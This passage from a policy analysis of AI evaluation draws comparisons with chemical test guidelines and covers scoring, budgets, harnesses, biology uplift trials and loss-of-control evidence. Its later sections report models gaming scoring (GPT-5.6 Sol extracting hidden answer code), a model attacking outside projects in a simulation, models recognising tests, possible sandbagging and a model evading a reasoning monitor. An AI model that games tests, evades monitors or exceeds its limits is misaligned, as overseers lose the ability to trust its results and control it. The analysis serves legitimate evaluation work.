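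The institutes also found faults in the tests. The models had run into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. In about half of the Intercode runs, the agent looked for a file that did not exist or that it could not read. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. UK AISI suggests checking that every task can be solved and considering whether to exclude tasks that repeatedly break. Test Guideline 202 sets a 10% limit for a comparable problem, sick control animals, but the institutes did not set a limit on broken tasks.

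The two published accounts disagree about which model was more sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse at temperatures above 0.85 and that Model F was less sensitive. The UK AISI summary reports that Model F's accuracy fell and Model E was largely unaffected. A reader with access to the logs could quickly check which account is correct.

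The strand on fraud and leaks was mostly about scoring. Singapore took about 160 tasks, most from seven public test suites, and other institutes translated them into eight languages. Some of the original tasks were written for chatbots, so the team changed requests for instructions into requests for action and wrote simulated tools for the agent. Singapore ran the main tests, and people fluent in each language judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

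Two AI models that judged the same runs disagreed with the human judges about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages the models were more lenient. If an AI judge disagreed 23% of the time and was more lenient every time, an agent that behaved safely in 40% of cases would appear to do so in 63%. An evaluator who used only the AI judges could therefore get a consistent but badly wrong result.

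The human scores also had a weakness, because on ordinary tasks with a hidden risk, the rules failed any agent that could not operate its tools. Such an agent could look unsafe without doing anything dangerous, so the participants recommended recording competence and safety separately.

In this exercise, the institutes mostly divided the work among themselves, whereas in a ring trial each laboratory repeats the whole procedure so that the organisers can measure how much the laboratories differ. The institutes' three recommendations for cyber tests cover settings, token limits and working environments, but not how closely two institutes' scores should agree when they run the same test. Korea and Singapore later ran a smaller exercise on data leaks, with more realistic tasks in customer service and office work, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using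 LLM Agents*.

### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST has started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), announced on 24 July (NIST, 2026), which avoids disagreement between laboratories by having NIST run every test. An outside organisation supplies a task with unpublished data, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, then publishes each model's name, score and statistical uncertainty.

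This reverses the OECD's arrangement, in which any competent laboratory can use the published method. NIST keeps the data and does the testing, so another government would have to trust NIST instead of a network of national inspection programmes. But no developer could train a model on the questions, and NIST would give every model the same test and score it by the same rules.

AITE opened with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them:

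| Test | Number of trials | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | Reading images used to tune tiny electronic devices |
| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 | Checking images of differences between genomes |
| Public safety event recognition | 3,000 | Spotting emergencies in images |

None of these is a dangerous capability evaluation. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, and to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data. That might allow some cyber or biological tests, though NIST has not announced any for AITE.

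### Tests that wear out

A test suite becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it can no longer tell them apart. Suppose two models answer 97 and 99 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 100 + 0.99 × 0.01 / 100) ≈ 2 percentage points

The gap is no larger than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. It could also be due to mistakes in the answer key. If three of the 100 official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%.

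Saturation also limits what a company can conclude about safety. A low score on a good test can help to rule out a dangerous capability. Once a model scores as well as an expert, the test can no longer do this, but the score does not prove that the model could help someone cause harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that in 2025 several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

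Chemical tests stay useful for longer than AI tests because water fleas do not get better at surviving solvents each year. After several years of laboratory work on a method, the OECD can therefore spend another one to three years turning it into a guideline and still expect to use it for decades. At that pace, an AI test might be saturated before governments adopted the guideline. A guideline could instead describe how to produce new and harder questions, but evaluators would then need a way to compare scores on the old and new sets.

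### Tests that leak

Publishing a set of questions for AI models can put the answers into later models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Those models may then score well because they have memorised the answers. This can happen unintentionally, since developers collect much of their training data from the internet. Test Guideline 202 does not have this problem, because publishing it does not change how water fleas respond to a chemical.

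One solution is to keep the questions private. But an outside evaluator who sends private questions to a developer's servers risks revealing them, and the developer will not want to hand over a valuable model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial of secure computing environments meant to protect both the questions and the model. OpenMined, the non-profit behind the software, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts. In March 2026, NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined on such evaluations.

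Such systems would let a guideline have a public part and a private part. The public part could explain the endpoint, how experts write and check the questions, the scoring and the validity criteria. A trusted body would keep the questions private. Outsiders could then criticise the design without being able to train models on the questions, but they would have to trust the body's assurance that the questions followed the published design.

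### Tests too dangerous to publish

Some questions would be hazardous even if no model ever trained on them, because a realistic test of a model's help with a biological weapon may contain information that an attacker could use. Canada's institute, whose case for openness AISI summarises, makes exceptions for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets, and for methods of getting around a model's safeguards.

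The OECD builds agreement on Test Guidelines through a process in which any toxicologist can point out a flaw in a draft. For the most dangerous AI tests, only people with clearance could do so. Small groups of governments can still work together in private. For example, NIST lists a preliminary assessment by the UK and US institutes of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But mutual acceptance among dozens of countries would be much harder if most of them could not see the method.

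Governments can also withhold more than the hazardous questions. The US administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework for advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. Outside experts can hardly judge whether a framework's tests are sound without knowing what those tests are.

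### From biology questions to a real laboratory

Validating a chemical test method requires showing that it is relevant to the hazard. To show this for an AI test, evaluators would need evidence that systems with higher scores are more able to cause harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants in the International Network's discussions left open whether evaluators need a theory of how that harm would occur.

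*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial and the largest published attempt to check biology tests against practical work. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All received four hours of training in using AI models. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

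The tasks represented the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as the model. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered their plan in advance. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

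| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew the cells successfully, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if the models made no difference. The first two results miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The third meets it but misses the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new causal claims.

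The models available at the start included o3 and several Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models, whose safety reports Reed and colleagues had compared. On SecureBio's virology test, o3 scored 44%, about twice the average for expert virologists. A reader of that score might have expected a novice with o3 to do much better than a novice with a search engine.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. The second is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to explain in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

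### What the trial can say about later models

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit, so it does not show that the models were useless. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

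Other results point to some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the evidence is compatible with anything from a small handicap to a large advantage.

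The upper end of that range applies only to the models and users in the trial. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as a worst case, because later models, better tools and more experienced users could change it.

A more accurate model could help if participants failed at cloning because the models gave them the wrong sequences, but it might help very little if they failed because they could not keep their cells free of contamination. A higher score on a virology test would not show which problem had held them back.

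One trial is therefore not enough to validate a test suite. To show that scores predict practical help, researchers would need to run similar trials of several models with different scores and check whether people using the higher-scoring models did better. Developers of chemical tests can do something similar in a few weeks by testing a panel of reference chemicals. Each AI comparison might take another 150 people and another summer, though a larger trial with fewer steps could be quicker.

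Because of the trial, regulators should now read a biology score well above the expert average as evidence that a model knows a great deal of virology and as a reason to run further tests. They cannot convert the score into an estimate of how much more likely a beginner is to succeed with the model's help. NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies until 22 February.

### Scoring the evidence on loss of control

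Trials with human volunteers are impossible for some hazards. Developers who follow the EU Code of Practice must assess the risk that people will lose control of an AI system, but researchers cannot responsibly let a system escape to find out whether their tests predicted it. Instead, they study behaviour that might contribute to loss of control, usually in artificial settings.

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of this kind. They looked at eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to make copies of oneself. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 cases to score. Three reviewers independently rated each case for construct validity (whether the study measured the property it claimed to measure), content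 validity (whether it covered all of the property) and external validity. They settled disagreements by majority vote, with these results:

| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

No study had good external validity. In many, the experimenters gave the model a strong hint or a choice with few harmless options, so it is unclear whether the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some supporting evidence of limited quality, not that the danger is unlikely.

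Of two studies on self-replication, one reported that models could copy themselves, and the other, using RepliBench, found that they still fell short on some of the necessary steps. The strongest study in the review, by researchers at Google DeepMind, was the only one to score well on both construct and content validity. It found that the models it tested mostly lacked situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.

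That result may already be out of date, because the review covers models only up to mid-2025. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model can tell the difference, a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

The ratings also depend on judgement. More generous scoring could change the verdict on situational awareness from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible". The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and they had no independent measure of the true risk to check their method against. Klimisch scores in chemical safety also depend on the reviewer, but they mainly rate a study's reliability. In this review, the reviewers mostly assessed relevance, which is harder to judge from well-kept records.

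### A working group on biological tests

The closest AI counterpart to an OECD expert group may be a group on biological tests of AI models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, convenes it with Beijing-based Concordia AI through a forum that NTI runs. SecureBio gives technical advice. The members come from organisations that test AI models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Evaluators in these places have had little technical contact with one another.

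The group intends to work out which settings two evaluations must share for their scores to be comparable. It will also examine whether published tests measure what their developers say they measure, whether repeated runs agree, and how scores relate to the results of trials with people. NTI separates three questions that evaluators sometimes confuse: what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, and how much it helps a person. For example, if a model refuses every dangerous request in a test, its safeguards worked in that test, but it may still be able to answer those requests without them.

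Unlike the OECD's experts, the members cannot turn their conclusions into a method that governments must recognise. They will not run or certify evaluations, and their guidance will be voluntary. They may discuss only public information, and may not exchange unpublished questions, exact prompts or test data. These limits make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, but they also prevent the group from running a ring trial with hidden questions among its members.

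In one of its first projects, all the members will receive the same test result and decide what they would do about it. If they disagree, the organisers will try to find out whether the members read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers, or had different thresholds for acting. EFSA and its German counterpart had this kind of dispute over bisphenol A.

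## Whether AI evaluation can be divided the same way

The division between Test Guidelines and GLP relies on what a test measures being independent of how the laboratory organises its work. For example, a laboratory that tests water fleas can reorganise its archive without changing what a solvent does to the animals. AI evaluation may not have that independence. Governments could settle the conduct rules now and leave the choice of tests open, or they could agree on common tests as well. They could also decide that tests and conduct are inseparable, because the way an evaluator runs a model changes what the evaluation measures.

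### Conduct rules first

The main argument for starting with conduct is that AI tests go out of date too quickly to standardise. In April 2026, OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI research. Only one of them appears in the same form in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September. OpenAI dropped one test because it was becoming saturated and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. It also replaced many of the problems in a third. A rule requiring evaluators to record the model version and keep the logs would have applied unchanged to both sets of tests.

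Records also help test authors find their own mistakes. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked models to pick out proteins that bind to a target from sets of five candidates. The model was not supposed to know that each set contained exactly one such protein. The transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a software setting with "single_true" in its name. Scores alone would not have revealed the leak. OpenAI has since retired the test.

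But two evaluators can keep perfect records and still produce scores that a regulator cannot compare. Another of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a warning threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. OpenAI trains its models not to answer some biological questions, and the published scores imply that GPT-6 Astra refused or avoided another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio, which tested the same model on other questions, leaves refusals out. Under SecureBio's rule, the score on OpenAI's test would be 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

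The same answers therefore put the model below or above the threshold, depending on the scoring rule. Conduct rules could require evaluators to disclose which rule they used, and a regulator with the logs could recalculate the score. But recalculation cannot recover an answer the model never gave. In earlier tests, SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some biology sets. A score based on the remaining questions may be weak evidence of how the models would have done on the ones they refused.

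### Common tests as well

With agreed tests, a score would mean the same in every country. METR's time horizon shows that an evaluator can standardise a fairly complex measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model would be expected to succeed in half its attempts. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the success rates. The result is the halfway point on that curve, like the EC50 in a water flea test.

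METR also updates its tests by announcing a new version and re-evaluating models under it, as it did when it enlarged its set of tasks and changed its software. A guideline for an AI test could be updated the same way, if new tasks were ready in time. In mid-2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable.

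A harder problem is the harness, the software around a model that provides its tools, memory, retries and control loop. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes two results on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and much higher with a custom adapter, a result that Willison (2026) gives as 99.9% in *GPT‑6 Astra*. A regulator could form quite different views of the model depending on which score it received.

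Both scores can be correct, because they answer different questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), guidance from May 2026, recommends choosing the harness according to the claim that the evaluation is meant to support:

| Claim | Recommended setup |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
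| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by a defined type of attacker with a defined budget |

A single standard harness suits the comparison in the second row but can underestimate what a model can do. For example, GPT-5.5 does better in OpenAI's simulated cyber attacks when the harness condenses earlier work and keeps the relevant parts. A regulator looking for dangerous capabilities would want that feature on, even if it didn't help another model.

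The International Network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, similarly says that scoring should always be comparable, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Governments could therefore agree on questions and scoring more easily than on a harness.

OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense because customers use Codex, and a bare model might look weaker than the product. But the company under evaluation is then recommending the test apparatus. An expert group writing a test method would want independent evidence that Codex brings out the model's full ability.

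### Budgets, cheating and instructions

The argument that a test and its conduct are inseparable starts from the fact that a score can change a lot even when the model and the tasks stay the same. In a UK AISI evaluation of simulated attacks on computer networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's guidance. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even the highest score was a lower bound on what the models could do.

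AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar pattern across several kinds of task. The best recent models could complete cyber tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of the models could complete the attack.

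Larger budgets help newer models more than older ones. In the institutes' joint exercise, doubling the token limit had made almost no difference to an openly available model. AISI found that the performance trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The budget therefore affects both individual models' scores and estimates of how fast AI is improving. But on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

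Cheating can change a result even more. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours, according to OpenAI's guidance.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced an even wider range. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

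| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these estimates robust. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

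UK AISI has measured how much the wording of instructions can change a model's behaviour. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The attacks were simulated and harmed nobody. An evaluator who reported results for only one version of the instructions would have given a misleading picture of the model's behaviour.

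These results show that the way an evaluator runs a model is part of the measurement, but test methods and conduct rules may still be separable. Chemical results also depend on test conditions such as temperature, which Test Guideline 202 sets and GLP requires the laboratory to record. An AI test method could likewise specify the harness, the budget and how to score cheating, while the conduct rules could require evaluators to keep the logs that reveal it. METR could calculate all three estimates because it had kept records of the runs.

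The comparison with temperature is limited because the best harness varies from model to model and improves every few months, whereas water at 20 °C is suitable for testing almost any solvent. If a method specified one harness, it would soon underestimate new models, but if it left the choice open, results would no longer be comparable.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike chemicals, language models can sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly (sandbagging). In one condition, the model had reason to keep its score below 50%, because a high score might lead the developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. It still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

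The model's reasoning makes the result less reassuring. In 52% of the samples in that condition, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with none in the version without the incentive. In some samples, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The score therefore can't show whether the model was honest because it had no inclination to sandbag or because it recognised the test.

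The problem persists in newer models. At the same reasoning setting, Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had three days to do this work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Some evaluators have withheld results for similar reasons. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Scheming research*). According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo cited the model's strong awareness of being tested. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 out of a system card because the model had often recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

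If a model mentions tests less often, evaluators cannot conclude that it is less aware of being tested. Forkast reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol's mentions fell, Apollo warned that the awareness might only have become less visible. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos 5 does not always put such awareness into words. Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

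More realistic tests may help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff, using simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but that work came from several models. A test method could set a maximum for how often a model visibly suspects a test, much as Test Guideline 202 limits the share of control animals that become immobile. However, a model that did not put its suspicions in its written reasoning would still pass.

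Awareness also causes a problem for the conduct rules. OpenAI found in one evaluation that merely telling GPT-6 Astra about a monitor on its reasoning could make it write much less, sometimes enough to evade the monitor. A water flea in a chemical test does not react to being inspected. Conduct rules for AI would therefore need to go beyond GLP and require evaluators to record what the model knew about the monitoring and, where possible, hide the monitoring from it. Evaluators would also need to keep transcripts out of future training data, or later models might learn to recognise the test.

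A model's awareness that it is being tested is the best evidence that the rules for a test and the rules for its conduct overlap. This awareness affects tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it knows. But a model that recognized a knowledge test could deliberately underperform, so an evaluator cannot ignore awareness there either.

### One biology evaluation in four layers

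Suppose a country wants to know whether a new AI model can troubleshoot virology experiments. The developer hires an outside institute to find out. The table divides this invented evaluation in the same way as a chemical study:

| Layer | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirement | Legislators | The developer must supply evidence on virology troubleshooting before release |
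| Test method | An expert group that governments recognise | The questions, the answer key, the treatment of refusals and the validity criteria |
| Conduct rules | Governments, for all AI evaluations | A signed plan, a responsible director, full logs, internal checks and an archive |
| Final decision | The regulator | Whether the result calls for safeguards, further tests or a delay |

The method provides 600 unpublished questions. The institute may use 400 to adjust its prompts and harness and must keep the other 200 for the reported score. It must test a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse. Under the validity criteria, an older reference model must score between 40% and 48%, and no more than 2% of the reported questions may fail because of technical faults.

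The evaluation director signs the plan on 1 June. After trials with the 400 questions, the institute chooses a harness with a search tool and a limit of 200,000 tokens per question. The director signs and dates an amendment to the plan before anyone runs the other 200 questions. The reference model scores 45%. Three questions fail because of a software fault, which is below the limit of four. The new model answers 130 of the remaining 197 correctly, or 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 73%.

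If the reference model had scored 30%, the evaluation would not have met the requirements of the test method, no matter how good the logs were. If the institute had deleted its logs, it would have broken the conduct rules, even if the 66% result was correct. And if the real danger was that the model could design new viruses, only the legislators or the regulator could have asked for a different test.

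Suppose a second institute tests the same model without the search tool and with a limit of 20,000 tokens. The new model scores 51%. The reference model scores 44%, because it is older and makes little use of a larger budget. The second institute has met both validity criteria and kept excellent records, yet its result is 15 points lower. None of the rules so far requires a minimum level of effort to get the model's best performance.

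### Where elicitation belongs

The expert group could make elicitation a performance criterion in the test method. For example, it could require evaluators to keep doubling the budget until a further doubling adds less than two points to the score. Like the OECD's performance standards, this would specify a result and leave evaluators free to choose the product. AISI is working on a similar idea, called "minimum informative budgets". It checks whether a model can still complete harder tasks when given more compute.

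Such a criterion would have exposed the second institute's small budget. But an evaluator needs many questions to tell whether a score has stopped rising. Suppose that doubling the budget turns 7% of answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of four points. With n questions, the standard error of the gain is:

√((0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²) / n)

With 50 questions, it is about 4.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With 400, it is about 1.6 points, and the evaluator would probably notice.

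In some tests, the score may not level off even at the largest budget available to the evaluator. The method could then require the evaluator to report the score as a lower bound, as OpenAI recommends. A budget criterion would also fail to detect an improvement that came from a tool nobody had tried. A reference model gives only partial protection, since a harness that suits an old model may limit a new one's performance.

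Another option is to leave elicitation to the study plan. METR works roughly this way, choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures on a small set of tasks before running the model on a larger, separate set. Evaluators can adapt to each model, and a dated plan would stop them from choosing the settings after seeing the final score. But the second institute could have written its small budget into a plan and followed it perfectly. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous capability would have an incentive to hire such an institute.

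Governments could instead write conduct rules that require evaluators to justify their elicitation in every evaluation. The EU Code of Practice comes close to this. According to Apollo Research (2026), it requires elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. A general duty would cover new hazards immediately and would not need rewriting when a better harness appeared.

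The weakness of a general duty is that somebody has to judge the justification. Quality assurance staff can confirm that a report explains its choice of budget, but they would need to know what resources a capable attacker could have and which tools help with virology to decide whether the budget was large enough. The conduct rules would be harder to apply consistently if inspectors had to answer such scientific questions, and the duty would achieve little if they accepted any written reason.

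The study plan offers the most flexibility but is the weakest safeguard on its own. A performance criterion gives the most comparable results but takes more work to write. The two could be combined as in the water flea test, where Test Guideline 202 limits how far apart the concentrations should be, the Study Director chooses the actual values, and GLP requires a dated record of that choice. For AI, the method could set the standard that elicitation must meet, the plan could name the harness and budget, and the conduct rules could require evaluators to record every setting they tried. A duty to justify would still be useful for new hazards that have no agreed method.

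The regulator would still have to handle some uncertainty. The EU Code requires safety margins, which serve a purpose similar to the factors toxicologists use to set an intake limit. A regulator with a warning threshold of 70% might act at 60% to allow for better elicitation after the evaluation. In the invented case, a score of 66% would then lead to safeguards, but a score of 51% still would not.

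### What mutual acceptance would require

Suppose the first institute is in Japan and the developer wants Canada to accept the institute's evaluation. Canada would first need to know that the institute had tested the model on sale. The product name is not enough to establish this, because different versions can share it. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in AISI's tests, but AISI later reported that a newer version with the same name had succeeded in three of ten attempts. Evaluators would need a way to identify the exact model, and the developer would have to declare any later change that could affect the result.

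Evaluators also need to identify which version of the safeguards they tested. UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI then updated them. UK AISI could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. A foreign regulator could have accepted the finding about the earlier safeguards, but would have had no evidence from UK AISI about the ones customers received.

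Canada and Japan would also need to recognise the same test method, including its rule on elicitation, and the same conduct rules. Both are members of the International Network, which has made most of its progress on conduct. Its guidance already covers the records that the invented institute would keep. But the guidance is voluntary, and the members' joint exercises have not produced a test method that they must all recognise.

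Somebody would then have to verify that the institute had followed the rules. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that private evaluators cannot fully replace a public inspectorate. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents, but METR needed the company's approval to publish. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". For mutual acceptance, Japan would need inspectors who could examine the logs without the developer's permission, and Canada would need a way to check those inspectors' work.

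The table shows how much of this system exists:

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A way to identify the model | Advice to record the version, provider and settings | A duty to report later changes to every regulator that relies on the evaluation |
| A common test method | Shared test suites, joint exercises and the start of work on minimum budgets | A method that governments have formally adopted, with validity criteria |
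| Common conduct rules | The Network's guidance and parts of the EU Code | Binding rules that apply in every participating country |
| Inspection | Private evaluators with limited access | Public inspectors and international checks on their work |
| A promise to accept results | Voluntary cooperation between institutes | An obligation like the one in the OECD's 1981 Decision |

The promise would have to differ from the one for chemicals, which rules out requests for repeat studies. An AI evaluation can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because computing gets cheaper and developers build better harnesses, whereas a sound water flea test can remain useful for decades. AISI expects falling prices to let more users afford larger budgets. The agreement would therefore need an expiry date, or a right to ask for a new evaluation when a better harness or a larger affordable budget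 could change the result.

Canada would also keep the right to interpret the score for itself. It might require safeguards at 60% and Japan only at 70%, but both could still rely on the same evaluation.
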